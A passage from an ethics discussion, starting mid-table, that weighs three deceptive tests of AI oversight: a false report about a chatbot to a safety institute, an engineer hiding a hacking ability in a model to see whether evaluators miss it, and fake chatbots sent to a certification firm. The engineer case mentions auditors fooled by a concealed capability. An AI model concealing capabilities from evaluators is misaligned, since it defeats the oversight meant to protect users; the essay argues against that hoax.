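| The hoax would show whether the checks fail | For one report only | Barely | Yes, for this firm |
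| Harm is small, reversible and falls on those responsible | No | No | Yes |
| The hoaxer will disclose promptly and answer for it | Possibly | Doubtful | Yes, with a plan on file |

The campaigner should not go ahead. She has no evidence that the institute repeats reports without checking them, and she could ask it to agree to a test. If officials believed her, they might warn the public about the chatbot because of a false report, which would harm its users and maker. If they spent a week disproving the claim, they would have a week less to work on real dangers. In the United States she might also be committing a crime.

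The engineer has better grounds for suspicion, since much the same trick fooled AISI's auditors. But another failure would add almost nothing to what the published experiments have already shown, and the hoax would put a model with a concealed hacking ability close to release while only he knew about it. If he fell ill, lost his job or lost his nerve, others might never find out. He can get better evidence by asking his employer and the evaluators to agree to a surprise test, and if they refuse without a good reason, he can report that.

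The hoax would be justified, provided that the researcher takes the usual precautions. The firm sells its approval and employs people to give it, so she would not be taking time from volunteers or an overstretched nonprofit. A firm that skips its checks is unlikely to agree to a test. Her results could also support or contradict her suspicion. If the firm approves all twenty chatbots, customers learn nothing from its badge, and its rate of false acceptances is probably above 69%. If it approves only the ten good ones, she will have to publish that she was wrong.

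She should get ethics approval, file a dated plan, ask a lawyer about the false names, and keep the badges off any public page. Even then, a clerk at the firm will have spent a day processing applications from fake companies, and she owes that person an explanation and probably an apology.
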